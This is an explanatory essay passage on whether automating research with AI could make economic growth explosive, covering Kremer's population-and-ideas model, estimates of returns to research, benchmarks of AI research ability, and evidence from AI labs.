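Some limits on growth would remain even with full automation. If the rate of technological progress is capped because experiments must be done in sequence, growth still accelerates, but only gradually, as in the version with 1 percent progress. Scarce resources could eventually stop the acceleration. If land and energy are harder to replace than the Cobb-Douglas function assumes, their share of income rises as machines multiply. By the condition above, growth would accelerate until that share reached about one-third, and then slow down. Trammell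 and Korinek expect a substantial period of accelerating growth before that point, because the share is so small now.

### Erdil and Besiroglu's three drivers

Erdil and Besiroglu's 2023 review presented these existing arguments as three drivers of explosive growth that rest on partly different assumptions.

One driver is the increasing returns described above. Erdil and Besiroglu found this argument persuasive partly because models with an idea production function fit several facts of economic history, including accelerating growth in the millennia when more output led to more people.

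Explosive growth could also come from a rapid increase in the number of AI workers, without new technology. This depends mainly on the cost of the computing power needed to replace one person. One estimate put that cost at about $15,000, assuming that AI software is as efficient as the brain. With an estimate of the brain's computing power ten times higher, explosive growth was considered unlikely at the hardware prices of the time. Those prices were expected to halve every two and a half years, which would make up the difference in a little over eight years. The calculation also left out the cost of robots, a serious omission for physical work.

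The remaining driver is the one-time rise in output from automating most tasks quickly, described in the previous section. Erdil and Besiroglu trusted this driver least, partly because they had no good way to estimate how many tasks would stay too expensive to automate.

A weakness in one driver does not rule out the others. For example, they judged it very unlikely that disappointing research would prevent explosive growth, because AI workers could multiply anyway. But all three drivers depend on AI being able to replace people in most or all tasks, so all three would fail if it could not.

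Erdil and Besiroglu examined nine objections to the prediction of explosive growth and found none decisive. They put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even, and warned against high confidence in either direction. Their main doubts concerned regulation, the pace of automation, and inputs such as land and energy that take time to expand. They also acknowledged that the prediction extends economic models far beyond the conditions in which anyone has tested them.

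### Feedback between fields of research

A single idea production function treats all research as one activity, but better software helps engineers design chips, and better chips run more software. These links matter because progress in AI directly enlarges the research workforce. If AI programs become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. With the number of chips fixed, software progress accelerates on its own only if the returns to software research exceed 1.

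*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek, 2026) models a network of such fields. The model has a technological loop, in which discoveries in one field make research in others more productive, and an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

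An example with invented numbers shows why the combination matters. Suppose a 1 percent gain in software leads to further gains of 0.8 percent in software and 0.5 percent in chips, while a 1 percent gain in chips leads to further gains of 0.2 percent in chips and 0.5 percent in software. Gains in either field alone would die out, because 0.8 and 0.2 are both below 1. But together, each round of gains soon becomes about 8 percent larger than the last, so progress accelerates. Measuring the returns in each field separately would miss this acceleration.

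In a simulation that Davidson and colleagues fitted to trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and 5 percent of the work in other fields led to infinite output within six years. This result is much stronger than the economy-wide estimate of one-third would suggest for automated research, because the simulation combines high returns in software with a small amount of automation elsewhere. They also find that bottlenecks, meaning tasks that hold up the rest, do not overturn the result if automation spreads through the tasks fast enough.

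The six-year figure is only as reliable as the trends it is based on. AI software has improved because of more computing power and discoveries in other fields, as well as more researchers. Crediting too much of that progress to the researchers would overstate what additional AI researchers could achieve. The general condition for growth to take off doesn't depend on the calibration, and it can be met without fully automating research in every field.

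### Data as a by-product of production

Machines can also improve without researchers. Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026), in *Data-Driven Automation*, model an economy in which performing a task generates data that make machines better at that task. A self-driving taxi company, for instance, records unusual traffic as it operates. Unlike machines, the data never wear out, and more data make machines more productive in the tasks they already do and able to take over new ones.

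If the capital stock is fixed, this process is slow. If machines eventually take over every task, the share that people perform keeps falling, but each halving takes longer than the one before. Machines may be able to do the remaining tasks, but they are not yet good enough at them to justify the cost of the computing power.

Farboodi and colleagues prove that output instead becomes infinite in finite time once people can invest in more capital, even if tasks are strong complements, extra data bring steeply diminishing returns, and capital wears out quickly. More capital produces more output and therefore more data. The data make all capital more productive, which speeds up investment. Growth stays finite with either data accumulation or investment alone.

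The acceleration condition helps explain why. Suppose that the productivity of machines rises with the amount of data raised to a power η (eta), which is below 1 because of diminishing returns. Data accumulate in proportion to output, so output serves as research effort, and the returns to research equal η. If capital is fixed, only data can accumulate, so the threshold is 1 and η is below it. If capital can grow and machines do almost every task, the threshold drops to nearly zero, and any positive η is enough.

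If only research is automated, its need for real-world data holds it back, because production supplies the data slowly. When production expands as well, the data arrives faster and research accelerates.

The theorem depends on the strong assumptions that machines can do every task once enough data exist, that all producers share their data freely, and that old data stay useful. The last assumption is doubtful if products and methods change quickly. The proof shows that output becomes infinite at some date, but without measured values for the returns to data, that date could be a few years or several centuries away.

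### What an infinite result means

No economy can produce an infinite amount, so each of these models must stop describing reality at some point before the date when it predicts infinite output. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a study of AI systems that improve their successors, compares this limit with that of ordinary exponential growth. An exponential curve can describe a bacterial population well until food runs short. Similarly, a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date can be useful if it fits a large part of the rise better than an exponential does.

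The same paper identifies a likely reason for the failure. The models treat feedback as continuous, but someone has to finish a better chip or factory before it can help make the next one. If each round of improvement takes at least some minimum time, only a finite number of rounds can happen before any given date, so output stays finite however large the gain from each round. Growth can still accelerate for a long time. Output could become infinite by some date only if the rounds kept getting shorter, with no lower limit.

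In the earlier example, the economy's doublings take 20 years, 10, 5 and so on, so it would reach infinity after 40 years. If a round of construction can at most double the economy and takes at least one year, the economy follows the original path through its fifth doubling, just before year 39, when it is 32 times its initial size. After that it doubles once a year. The original model therefore correctly predicts explosive growth for nearly all of the 40 years, although the economy never reaches infinity.

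If growth rose from 10 percent to 20 and then 30, the economy would be accelerating but not necessarily on a path to infinity, since many finite paths begin the same way. The acceleration condition assumes that λ and φ stay constant at every level of technology, but discoveries could become much harder to make at levels nobody has reached. If only a finite number of useful technologies exist, progress must eventually stop. Values of λ and φ measured today are therefore better evidence about the start of an acceleration than about how far it would go.

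## The historical record: population, ideas and the break in the loop

Before AI, population growth could make economic growth accelerate. Extra output meant more food, so more children survived to work and invent. On the usual estimates, world growth sped up for thousands of years while that link held. Part of the case for explosive growth is that AI would restore the link by letting extra output go into building machines that work and invent.

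### How people and ideas multiplied each other

The loop has three steps. More people have more ideas, because each person has some chance of inventing something that everyone else can copy. Better ideas let them produce more from the same land. Near subsistence, where families make little more than they need to survive, the extra output supports extra people, who have more ideas. The last step comes from the theory the English economist Thomas Malthus published in 1798. *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch* (Ashraf and Galor, 2011) summarizes the theory's central claim that better technology raised incomes only temporarily and eventually left a larger but not much richer population.

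Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, put the loop into equations. Output depends on technology A, population P and a fixed amount of land, which he set to 1:

Y = A × P^a.

The exponent a is the weight of labor. It is below 1 because each additional farmer has less land to work, so output per person falls as population grows. Kremer assumed that population always adjusts until output per person is back at its subsistence level. If the weight of land, 1 − a, is one-third and better farming raises A by 10 percent, population grows by 33 percent before crowding uses up the gain. In general,

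growth of population = growth of technology / (1 − a).

This is the earlier formula for an economy with a fixed input, except that people take the place of capital. Kremer also assumed that each person's chance of inventing something is the same in a large population as in a small one, which gives

growth of technology = θP,

where θ is research productivity per person. (This is the idea production function with both exponents set to 1.) Combining the two equations gives

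growth of population = θP / (1 − a).

The population's percentage growth rate is therefore proportional to its size. At two billion people, the population grows at twice the rate it did at one billion, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before.

### Growth rates and population size

Kremer tested this prediction on estimates of world population from one million BC to 1990. He divided the record into 37 periods and compared the population at the start of each with the growth rate that followed. Each additional billion people was associated with about 0.52 percentage points of extra growth a year, and population accounted for 92 percent of the variation in growth rates. The last column below applies the 0.52-point figure to a selection of his dates.

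| Year | World population | Yearly growth in the period that followed | Growth at 0.52 points per billion people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BC | 4 million | 0.0045 percent | 0.002 percent |
| 1000 BC | 50 million | 0.14 percent | 0.03 percent |
| AD 1 | 170 million | 0.06 percent | 0.09 percent |
| 1000 | 265 million | 0.19 percent | 0.14 percent |
| 1500 | 425 million | 0.25 percent | 0.22 percent |
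| 1800 | 900 million | 0.58 percent | 0.47 percent |
| 1900 | 1.6 billion | 0.83 percent | 0.85 percent |
| 1960 | 3.0 billion | 2.0 percent | 1.6 percent |
| 1980 | 4.5 billion | 1.8 percent | 2.3 percent |

The fit is good from 1500 to 1900 and rough before that. In 1000 BC, growth was about five times what the relationship implies. The 92 percent figure also depends heavily on the last two centuries, when growth rates were high. When Kremer gave more weight to long periods, in which wars and plagues average out, the figure fell to 62 percent, although the estimated effect of population hardly changed.

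The ancient numbers are partly guesswork. Estimates for dates after 200 BC draw on sources such as Roman and Chinese censuses, but earlier ones rest on archaeology and anthropology. For 4000 BC, Kremer's main source, a 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, gives 7 million people, while another estimate gives 86.5 million. Kremer repeated the test with three other data sets and found effects between 0.50 and 0.82 points per billion people. He also argued that random errors would tend to hide the relationship. If historians underestimate the population at one date, growth after that date looks too fast, which makes small populations appear to grow quickly.

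A more basic difficulty is that the pattern doesn't prove that people caused the inventions. Each discovery might have made the next one easier, however many people there were. Kremer calculated that this explanation would need a φ of about 4. Technology's growth rate should then have risen eightfold when its level doubled after the Second World War, but nothing close to that increase occurred.

Long-run figures for world output add little independent evidence. *Estimating world GDP, one million B.C. — Present* (DeLong, 1998) takes its population numbers from Kremer and, in one version, infers incomes before 1820 from population growth. What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023) traces Angus Maddison's estimates for the years before 1500 largely to the same 1978 atlas. Curves fitted to world output, some of which project explosive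 growth within decades, are therefore a disputed summary of much the same data.

### Five regions that rising seas separated

Kremer's other test compares isolated regions and doesn't use growth rates. Around 10,000 BC, melting ice flooded the land bridges that had joined the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island. For thousands of years afterward, people in each region could use almost none of the inventions made in the others. If the regions started with similar technology and population density, those with the most land had the most inventors and should have advanced fastest.

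| Region | Land area, million km² | People per km² around 1500 |
|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.018 to 0.074 |
| Flinders Island | 0.0007 | 0 |

The regions' levels of technology around 1500 followed the same order as their land areas. The Old World was ahead of the Americas, where the Aztecs and Maya had farming, cities and elaborate calendars. Australians lived by hunting and gathering. Tasmanians did too, but without boomerangs, spear-throwers or stone tools with handles, and they had lost the ability to make bone tools. The last inhabitants of Flinders Island died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. Kremer calculated that if population had no effect on technology, the four regions still inhabited would fall in this order by chance once in 24 times, and all five, including Flinders Island,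 once in 120.

Those odds treat every order as equally likely, which favors the theory. Davidson points out that Eurasia may have had better plants and animals to domesticate than Australia. The magnitudes also fit less well than the ranking. To reproduce the Old World's density, Kremer needed an effect of population about six times as strong as in his first test. With that value, the model predicts only 0.06 people per square kilometer in the Americas, a sixth of the estimated density. He attributed part of the gap to differences in land quality and to treating sub-Saharan Africa as fully connected to the rest of the Old World. The comparison is fairly good evidence that small, isolated groups invent slowly and can even lose what they know, but much weaker evidence of the exact rate at which a growing population speeds up invention.

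### Why output stopped producing workers

World population took 48 years to grow from 4 billion to 8 billion, from 1974 to 2022, slightly longer than the previous doubling. If Kremer's relationship had continued, it would have taken only about 24 years. Kremer recounts that Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues extended the older trend in 1960, presumably as a joke, and concluded that population would become infinite on Friday, November 13, 2026. Population growth has slowed since the 1960s.

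The explanation is the demographic transition, the shift from large families to small ones as countries become rich. When wages rise, especially women's, parents give up more income for the time they spend on children. Parents who want their children to be educated also tend to have fewer of them. Fertility in developed countries has fallen since about 1880 even as incomes have risen. Higher output then made people richer and better educated but no longer led to larger populations.

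Kremer's fuller model shows how the loop could have ended itself. Population can grow only so fast, but technology improves faster and faster as population rises. Eventually output grows faster than population, so income per person rises. Once income is high enough, parents choose to have fewer children and population growth slows.

After that change, people could still accumulate capital and technology but not labor, which has a weight of about two-thirds in production. By the condition in the previous section, returns to research of one-third are then too low for growth to keep accelerating. This matches the fairly constant growth of the richest countries since 1900. The acceleration may also have ended because discoveries became much harder to make in the 20th century. Davidson concluded that the demographic transition mattered more, because in several growth models, growth would have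 accelerated even with discoveries as hard as they have been if population had kept responding to output. He still regarded the cause as uncertain.

### Steady growth from rising research effort

Growth in rich economies has been constant since then, but Jones (2022) argues in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* that it has depended on a series of increases that cannot continue forever. He divides the American growth rate since the 1950s, about 2 percent a year per person, roughly as follows.

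| Source of growth | Percentage points a year |
|---|---|
| A larger share of people doing research | 0.7 |
| More education | 0.5 |
| Population growth, which adds researchers | 0.3 |
| Better use of workers' talents and other resources | 0.3 |
| A larger share of people in work | 0.2 |

Jones calls this a back-of-the-envelope calculation, and the split between the two research rows depends on an assumed value of one-third for the returns to research. The reasoning behind it is firmer. People cannot spend more than their whole lives in school, and the share of people doing research cannot exceed 100 percent. In the long run, only population growth can keep incomes growing, and a population growing by 1 percent a year would support income growth of about 0.3 percent a year. The slowdown may already have begun. The number of American researchers grew by 3.4 percent a year between 1981 and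 2003, but by only 2.1 percent a year from 2003 to 2018.

Population may not keep growing. Women need to have slightly more than two children on average to keep it constant, and United Nations figures from 2019 put the average at 1.7 in high-income countries and in China, and 1.3 in Italy and Spain. *The End of Economic Growth?* (Jones 2022) finds that a shrinking population would produce fewer and fewer new ideas. If population shrank by 1 percent a year, income per person would approach a ceiling only 60 to 90 percent above today's level, and technology would take roughly a century to get halfway there. Jones calls this outcome the "Empty Planet".

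Giving more people the opportunity to do research could postpone the slowdown. Fewer than 10 million people do research, one or two in every thousand, and many talented people in poorer countries never get the chance. Jones estimates that multiplying the number of researchers by seven would eventually raise income by about 90 percent, though the boost to growth would be temporary. He names AI that replaces human researchers as another way to avoid the slowdown. On this account, 2 percent growth is a poor baseline for a future without AI, because if growth does not speed up, it will most likely slow down.

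### Britain's escape from dependence on land

Many economists attribute the rise of modern growth more to a change in how people produced things than to the number of inventors. *When Did Growth Begin?* (Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2025) provides detailed evidence for England from 1250 to 1870. When the amount of land is fixed, more workers mean lower wages unless productivity improves. The Black Death and later plagues halved England's population between 1300 and 1450, and wages rose steeply. As the population recovered, wages fell, and by 1630 both were almost exactly at their 1300 levels. If productivity had improved in the meantime, the same number of workers would have earned more.

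Using this relationship, Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that productivity growth was zero before 1600, 2 percent a decade from 1600 to 1800, and 5 percent a decade after 1810. The last figure is surprisingly low for the industrial revolution. If they assume that land stayed as important as before, they get 16 percent a decade. The estimates differ because the weight of land in production fell from 0.54 to 0.29 in the century after 1760.

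Coal made this possible. Almost every source of energy used to take up land, because draught animals need pasture, human workers need crops and firewood needs forests. England and Wales used 65 petajoules of energy in 1560, about a tenth of it from coal. By 1850 they used 1,835 petajoules, 92 percent of it from coal. The formula for fixed inputs implies that productivity growth of 5 percent a decade can support output growth of about 9 percent a decade when land has a weight of 0.54, and 17 percent when it has a weight of 0.29, provided that people and capital keep pace.

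The estimates don't refute Kremer. The very slow progress that his figures imply for 1200 to 1500 is within the estimates' margin of error, England was a small part of the world, and a larger population may have made the steam engine more likely. But the estimates do suggest that his first test gives too smooth a picture. Davidson similarly reports that a model based on the population loop underpredicts growth around the industrial revolution. He thinks the loop was probably important, but not the full explanation.

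If growth rose because people escaped a bottleneck, history gives less reason to expect growth to accelerate on its own. Another jump would require escaping another bottleneck. Full automation would do that, since human labor now limits production much as land once did. This fits the more modest claim that an economy can grow quickly by copying itself.

Suppose automation halved the weight of human labor over a century, about what coal did to the weight of land in Britain. If technology improved by 1 percent a year, long-run growth would rise from 1.5 percent to 3 percent. The same formula gives 20 percent for a fully automated economy. On these numbers, growth after an AI revolution as large as the industrial revolution would be far from explosive unless AI also made technology improve much faster.

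### Whether machine workers would restore the loop

Davidson reads the record more optimistically. Before about 1880, more ideas led to more output, which led to more people, who produced more ideas. If AI systems could do all the work that people do, more output could again lead to more minds. He argues that accelerating growth should then be the default expectation, because growth accelerated the last time this loop operated. He isn't much troubled that 30 percent growth has no precedent. By his figures, world growth first passed 0.03 percent a year around 5000 BC, 0.3 percent around 1400 and 3 percent shortly after 1900, so anyone who ruled out rates higher than those already seen would have been wrong repeatedly. The first two dates, however, depend on the uncertain ancient estimates.

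The new loop would be much stronger than the old one in one respect, because extra output could increase the number of machine workers far faster than it ever increased the number of people. World population never grew much faster than 2 percent a year, a rate that doubles it in about 34 years, and a child needs many years of care and teaching before doing an adult's work. Extra income also had little effect on family size. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that doubling real incomes in preindustrial England raised population growth by just 3 to 6 percentage points a decade, and that after a plague the population took more than a century to recover half its losses. A company that doubles its income can order twice as many machines the same year, and it can copy a trained AI system without training it again. In the first section's example, an economy that reinvested 80 percent of its output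 doubled its machine workers in a little over two years.

Other differences weaken the analogy. A farming family could raise a new worker with food and simple tools, but a machine worker needs chips, motors and electricity. The loop would therefore close only if mines, power plants and chip factories could expand along with the robots. Kremer's model also assumes that each additional person has a separate chance of discovering something new, whereas copies of one AI system may think alike. Finally, people had children for reasons other than profit, while owners would build machine workers only if they expected a profit and chose to reinvest it.

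Historical and modern estimates of the returns to research also differ. The historical loop could accelerate only if these returns exceeded the weight of land, which Bouscasse and colleagues put at 0.54 for preindustrial England and Kremer put at one-third. The modern estimate of the returns is also one-third, so the historical loop would not have accelerated with today's returns. Kremer arrived at returns of 2, six times as high, partly by attributing all modern technological progress to population growth, whereas Jones attributes less than a quarter of it to that source.

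Discoveries may have been easier in the past, or the loop may have contributed less to the acceleration than Kremer thought. Neither would stop a fully automated economy from accelerating, because land and other natural resources now carry much less weight than land did then. But that conclusion rests on present-day measurements and the assumption of full automation, and the acceleration before 1880 adds only modest support.

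The way the old loop ended is also a reason for caution. After thousands of years, it broke within a few generations because growth changed how people lived. A forecaster in 1850 who understood the loop, but didn't know that prosperity would lead to smaller families, would have predicted explosive growth for the 20th century. Machine production doesn't depend on family size, but the people who own and regulate the machines might respond to rapid growth in ways that are just as hard to foresee.

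## What additional researchers and AI copies add

Historical evidence leaves the returns to research uncertain by a factor of six. Modern evidence is more direct, because companies and governments record their research spending and engineers record how fast particular technologies improve. AI companies have also begun to measure what machine researchers contribute.

### Why extra researchers differ from extra workers

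In production, each extra worker adds less than the one before because all the workers share the same machines. In the first section's example, doubling only the workers raises output by 59 percent, while doubling the machines as well doubles output. An automated economy could build more of both, so these diminishing returns need not last.

Extra equipment also cannot stop researchers from duplicating each other's work, which λ captures, or from using up the easier ideas, which lowers φ. Proving a known theorem again adds nothing, even though copying a machine shop would double its output.

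Researchers also need laboratories, materials and computers. Investment can fix a shortage of these, just as it can fix a shortage of machines in a factory. In practice, losses from such a shortage are hard to separate from other losses, because most measurements of research combine people and equipment.

### The rising cost of steady progress

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) divided a technology's growth rate by the number of researchers working on it. They calculated the number of researchers by dividing research spending by the wages of highly skilled workers, so the count rises with spending on laboratories as well as on scientists.

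Figures for the whole economy could mislead, because many additional researchers work on new products, and each existing product might still be as easy to improve as ever. Bloom and colleagues therefore also studied individual firms and single lines of research, including computer chips, crop yields and medicines. In almost every case, research effort rose substantially while growth per researcher fell sharply. The blog Nintil describes a 2020 follow-up by Boeing and Hünermund that applied the same method outside the United States, with similar results.

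The best-known case is Moore's law, which says that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Sustaining it now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, so growth per researcher has fallen by about 94 percent.

Returns in this field are nevertheless high. The number of transistors doubled about 21 times over the period, and each doubling needed only about 15 percent more research effort than the last, so the returns to research, λ/(1 − φ), are about 5. For the American economy as a whole, research effort has to double every 13 years just to keep income growth constant, which implies returns of roughly one-third, the value used in earlier sections.

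| Field | Returns to research | Increase in effort needed each time the technology doubles |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip | 5 | 1.15 times |
| Whole American economy | about 1/3 | 8 times |
| Corn and soybean yields | about 0.15 to 0.25 | 16 to 100 times |

The range for crops depends on which research one counts. These figures are also calculated as if the counted research produced all the progress in each field. If some of that progress came from farmers' experience or from ideas developed elsewhere, the true returns are lower.

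Returns of one-third are too low to meet the acceleration condition while people are still needed in production. Under full automation, where the threshold is 5 percent or less, even the low estimates for crops would meet it. The value for chips would exceed the threshold in either case, but transistors per chip are a poor measure of output because a denser design is useful only after someone has built a factory to make it. Most of the economy also improves far more slowly than chips do.

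These estimates give only the ratio of λ to 1 − φ. Returns of 5 are equally consistent with a λ of 1 and a φ of 0.8 or a λ of 0.5 and a φ of 0.9. The two cases look the same while research grows smoothly. But if companies suddenly created a hundred times as many researchers, progress would at first be 100 times as fast with a λ of 1 and only 10 times as fast with a λ of 0.5.

### Ten copies or one fast worker

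If research output rises with the square root of the number of researchers working in parallel, 100 copies of an AI researcher produce 10 times as much as one. Doubling output takes four times as many copies, and quadrupling it takes 16 times as many.

Making a researcher faster avoids this penalty. A researcher who works ten times as fast does ten years of work in one year, and each piece can build on the one before. Ten copies working side by side can't build on each other's work in the same way, because in January none of them can use what the others will learn by June. The table compares some workforces with a single researcher at normal speed.

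| Workforce | Progress if λ is 0.5 | Progress if λ is 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 copies at normal speed | 3.2 times | 5.6 times |
| 1 researcher at 10 times the speed | 10 times | 10 times |
| 100 copies at normal speed | 10 times | 32 times |
| 10 copies at 10 times the speed | 32 times | 56 times |

AI systems can be both numerous and fast. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, the research organization Forethought imagines an AI company that replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. Total thinking rises 900-fold. With a λ of 0.5, progress would be 164 times as fast as before, whereas replacing each researcher with 900 AI systems that think at human speed would make it only 30 times as fast.

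Both numbers depend on the assumption that everything else in research speeds up along with the thinking. Suppose a project takes 100 days, with 80 spent on thinking and programming and 20 on waiting for experiments, each of which depends on the result of the last. Researchers who work ten times as fast would finish in 28 days, or 3.6 times as fast. At 100 times the speed, they would need almost 21 days. However fast they work, they still have to wait 20 days for the experiments, so the project can't go more than five times as fast. More copies can't get past this limit either, unless they find a way to do without some of the experiments.

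### When copies make the same mistakes

The simplest use for extra copies is to try the same problem many times. If each attempt has a 10 percent chance of success, ten attempts have a 65 percent chance of at least one success, and 44 attempts have a 99 percent chance. These odds assume that the attempts fail independently, and a success is useful only if somebody can recognize the right answer.

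Copies of one model fall short of the first requirement because they share the same training and parameters. Chance variation gives them different wording and sometimes different approaches, but they tend to lack the same facts and favor the same methods. If a model cannot solve 40 percent of the problems in a field, no number of copies will get past 60 percent. Similarity also limits how much voting improves accuracy. If 101 judges are each right 60 percent of the time on yes-or-no questions, their majority is right about 98 percent of the time when they judge independently, but only 60 percent of the time when they always give the same answer.

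*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compared AI models with human experts on AI research tasks. The strongest human experts began by measuring how much results varied between identical runs, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1, a model from the AI company Anthropic, rarely repeated an experiment to check its result, a habit its copies would share. One researcher with this habit will sometimes mistake luck for progress, and a thousand copies will do so more often, because the best of many worthless results looks better than the best of a few. If results vary only by chance, the best of ten will typically be about 1.5 standard deviations above the average, and the best of a thousand about 3.2. Adding copies without careful checks can therefore make the winning idea less trustworthy.

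Good work is especially hard to recognize when no experiment can quickly show whether it is good. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had experienced AI safety researchers compare research proposals, and kept 92 pairs on which the researchers had strong and fairly consistent preferences. Claude Fable 5 picked the preferred proposal 60 percent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 percent for human researchers and 50 percent for guessing. With so few pairs, the model's score could easily be off by ten points. Still, a company that asked a thousand AI copies for proposals would currently need people to choose among the proposals.

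In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) found a similar gap in political science. The newest models designed better studies than those a leading researcher had published, but mostly failed to pick better questions.

### Measuring an AI researcher

TasteVal tests whether a model can choose informative experiments and draw the right conclusions from them. Jaffe and Sherburn wrote eight new tasks in AI research, such as choosing training data and training small language models. The model being tested describes an experiment to a second AI system, which carries it out and reports the result, so the model never writes code. The two repeat this until they have used 40 hours on one H100, an Nvidia chip, or 120 hours have passed. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, at least two on each task, and models are compared with the best human attempt on each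 task.

Jaffe and Sherburn measured how much computing time a model needed to match a given score. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the human standard, with a plausible range of 1.15 to 4.4. It cost $282 per attempt, while an expert cost $9,123, mostly in salary. Among leading models, efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

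The quality of the final results has improved much more slowly, doubling about every 15 months since 2023 without accelerating. Newer models therefore reach a given result far sooner, but improving on it is hard. This matters for economic growth, which depends on how far technology advances as well as on how quickly researchers reproduce a known standard.

Jaffe and Sherburn also sorted 540 of the models' final submissions by how much each departed from published work. None contained a component that was new to the literature, and neither did about 1,600 other experiments from the most efficient runs. The human experts didn't invent anything either, so the result may partly reflect tasks that reward combining known methods. The finding is also specific to this test, since AI systems have produced new results in other fields, notably mathematics.

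The models did worse when they had to work out for themselves what counted as success. On four tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method from an older model, Claude Opus 5.0, and its efficiency dropped by about half. Four tasks are too few to rule out chance, but the drop may matter because real research usually lacks a ready-made score.

A side experiment compared a single copy of Claude Opus 4.8, which both designed the experiments and wrote the code, with two copies that divided the work. The two setups were about equally efficient, but the pair cost $190 per run and the single agent $101. The comparison was not perfectly matched, and the margin of error allows for a fairly large gain or loss from adding the second agent. Still, there was no sign that the second agent made up for its cost on a task that one agent could handle alone.

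Having one agent think for longer looked more promising, though the data are again consistent with no gain. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5.0 keep thinking while its experiments ran, its efficiency rose by 38 percent and total cost rose by 53 percent.

None of these experiments measures λ. Each run had one chip and performed one experiment at a time, so a score of 2 means reaching the same result in half the time on the same hardware. Twice as many chips might not have done as well, because a larger cluster only allows more experiments in each round, whereas a longer run gives a researcher more chances to learn from results.

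### Returns to research on AI software

Progress in AI software can accelerate without more chips only if the returns to software research exceed 1. *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) concludes from the record of algorithmic progress that returns could exceed 1.

The evidence is thin, however. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* gives estimates for computer vision, for language models and for reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error. In these estimates, a lot of the probability falls on returns above 1, but plenty falls below. Researchers have only poor measures of the effort that went into the software and of how much it improved.

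Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* puts the returns between 0.4 and 3.6, with a central value of about 1.2. If λ is 0.5 and the returns are 1.2, progress speeds up by 6 percent when software doubles in efficiency. The number of AI researchers doubles, which makes progress 1.41 times as fast, but discoveries also become harder, which divides the pace by 1.33. The table repeats the calculation for the ends of the range, where the results are very different.

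| Returns to software research | Pace of progress after one doubling | Pace after ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.59 times the old pace | 0.006 times |
| 1.2 | 1.06 times | 1.8 times |
| 3.6 | 1.28 times | 12 times |

At the central value, software that is a thousand times as efficient improves less than twice as fast as before. Most of the speed-up would come at the beginning, when AI systems first replace human researchers. Forethought's central guess for that first jump is a factor of eight, far below the 164 in the example above, mainly because the company would still have the same chips for its experiments. Forethought estimates about a 60 percent chance that automation would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20 percent chance that it would compress more than ten years. It acknowledges that these results depend heavily on guesswork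 and judgment.

Shared computing power is the main reason to doubt the higher estimates. AI companies have added chips and researchers at the same time, so their record doesn't show what additional researchers would achieve with the same chips. If research follows a Cobb-Douglas function in which thinking and experiments have equal weight, returns of 1.2 when both grow fall to 0.6 when only thinking grows, which is well below the threshold. Copies of an AI researcher also need chips to run on, which leaves fewer for experiments.

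If experiments are harder to replace than that function assumes, the limit is stricter. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) used data from leading AI companies to estimate how easily researchers and computing power replace each other. In the baseline estimate they were good substitutes, which would allow progress to accelerate. When the calculation instead assumed that useful experiments must grow with the largest models, the elasticity of substitution fell to about zero. So the result depends on whether researchers can learn from small experiments what will work in a large model, which can't be determined from data on past spending.

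Eth and Davidson accept that costly experiments and training runs that last months could slow progress. They reply that better algorithms have repeatedly made both cheaper, so each could shrink as software improves. TasteVal lends this some support, since a researcher who chooses experiments twice as well needs half as many hours. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their three-month trend into an existing forecasting model, the estimated chance that better judgment about experiments would be enough for runaway progress rose from 51 to 88 percent. They call this a naive extrapolation. It assumes that judgment improves as fast in research on large clusters of chips as it does on tasks that need only one chip.

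### Whether AI companies have sped up

Companies that build AI were using it heavily in their own research by late 2026, so any strong feedback should appear there first. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant acceleration in the company's AI research as a whole. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company's internal index of AI capability had risen at a steady rate. Gemini 4 Argon scored above that trend, which Google DeepMind attributed to more computing power and organizational investment.

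Extensive automation can easily have this result. If programming takes up 40 percent of the time on a project and AI makes it instantaneous, the project goes only 1.7 times as fast. The gain is smaller if people have to check the code, and it may not show up in the overall trend if discoveries are becoming harder to make.

Six weeks after Argon's release, Google DeepMind's Koray Kavukcuoglu called recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors, a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). He did not claim that the process runs without people (Faisal, *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, 2026). Days earlier, Kavukcuoglu had described AI agents that control part of the lab's computing power and run experiments for the next Gemini model, but said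 that full self-improvement was still far away (Faisal, *Google DeepMind Just Handed AI Agents the Keys to Its Own Compute*, 2026).

Both accounts can be true, because AI can be a major source of progress without changing its pace if it replaces gains that used to come from other sources. The situation may also have changed since Google released three more Gemini 4 models after Argon, though those models differed mainly in how they traded speed for depth, and four releases in five weeks don't show how fast capability is rising. The October report is the stronger evidence because it compares progress with an earlier trend, but it covers only one company and stops before the latest models.

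### Why other fields may differ

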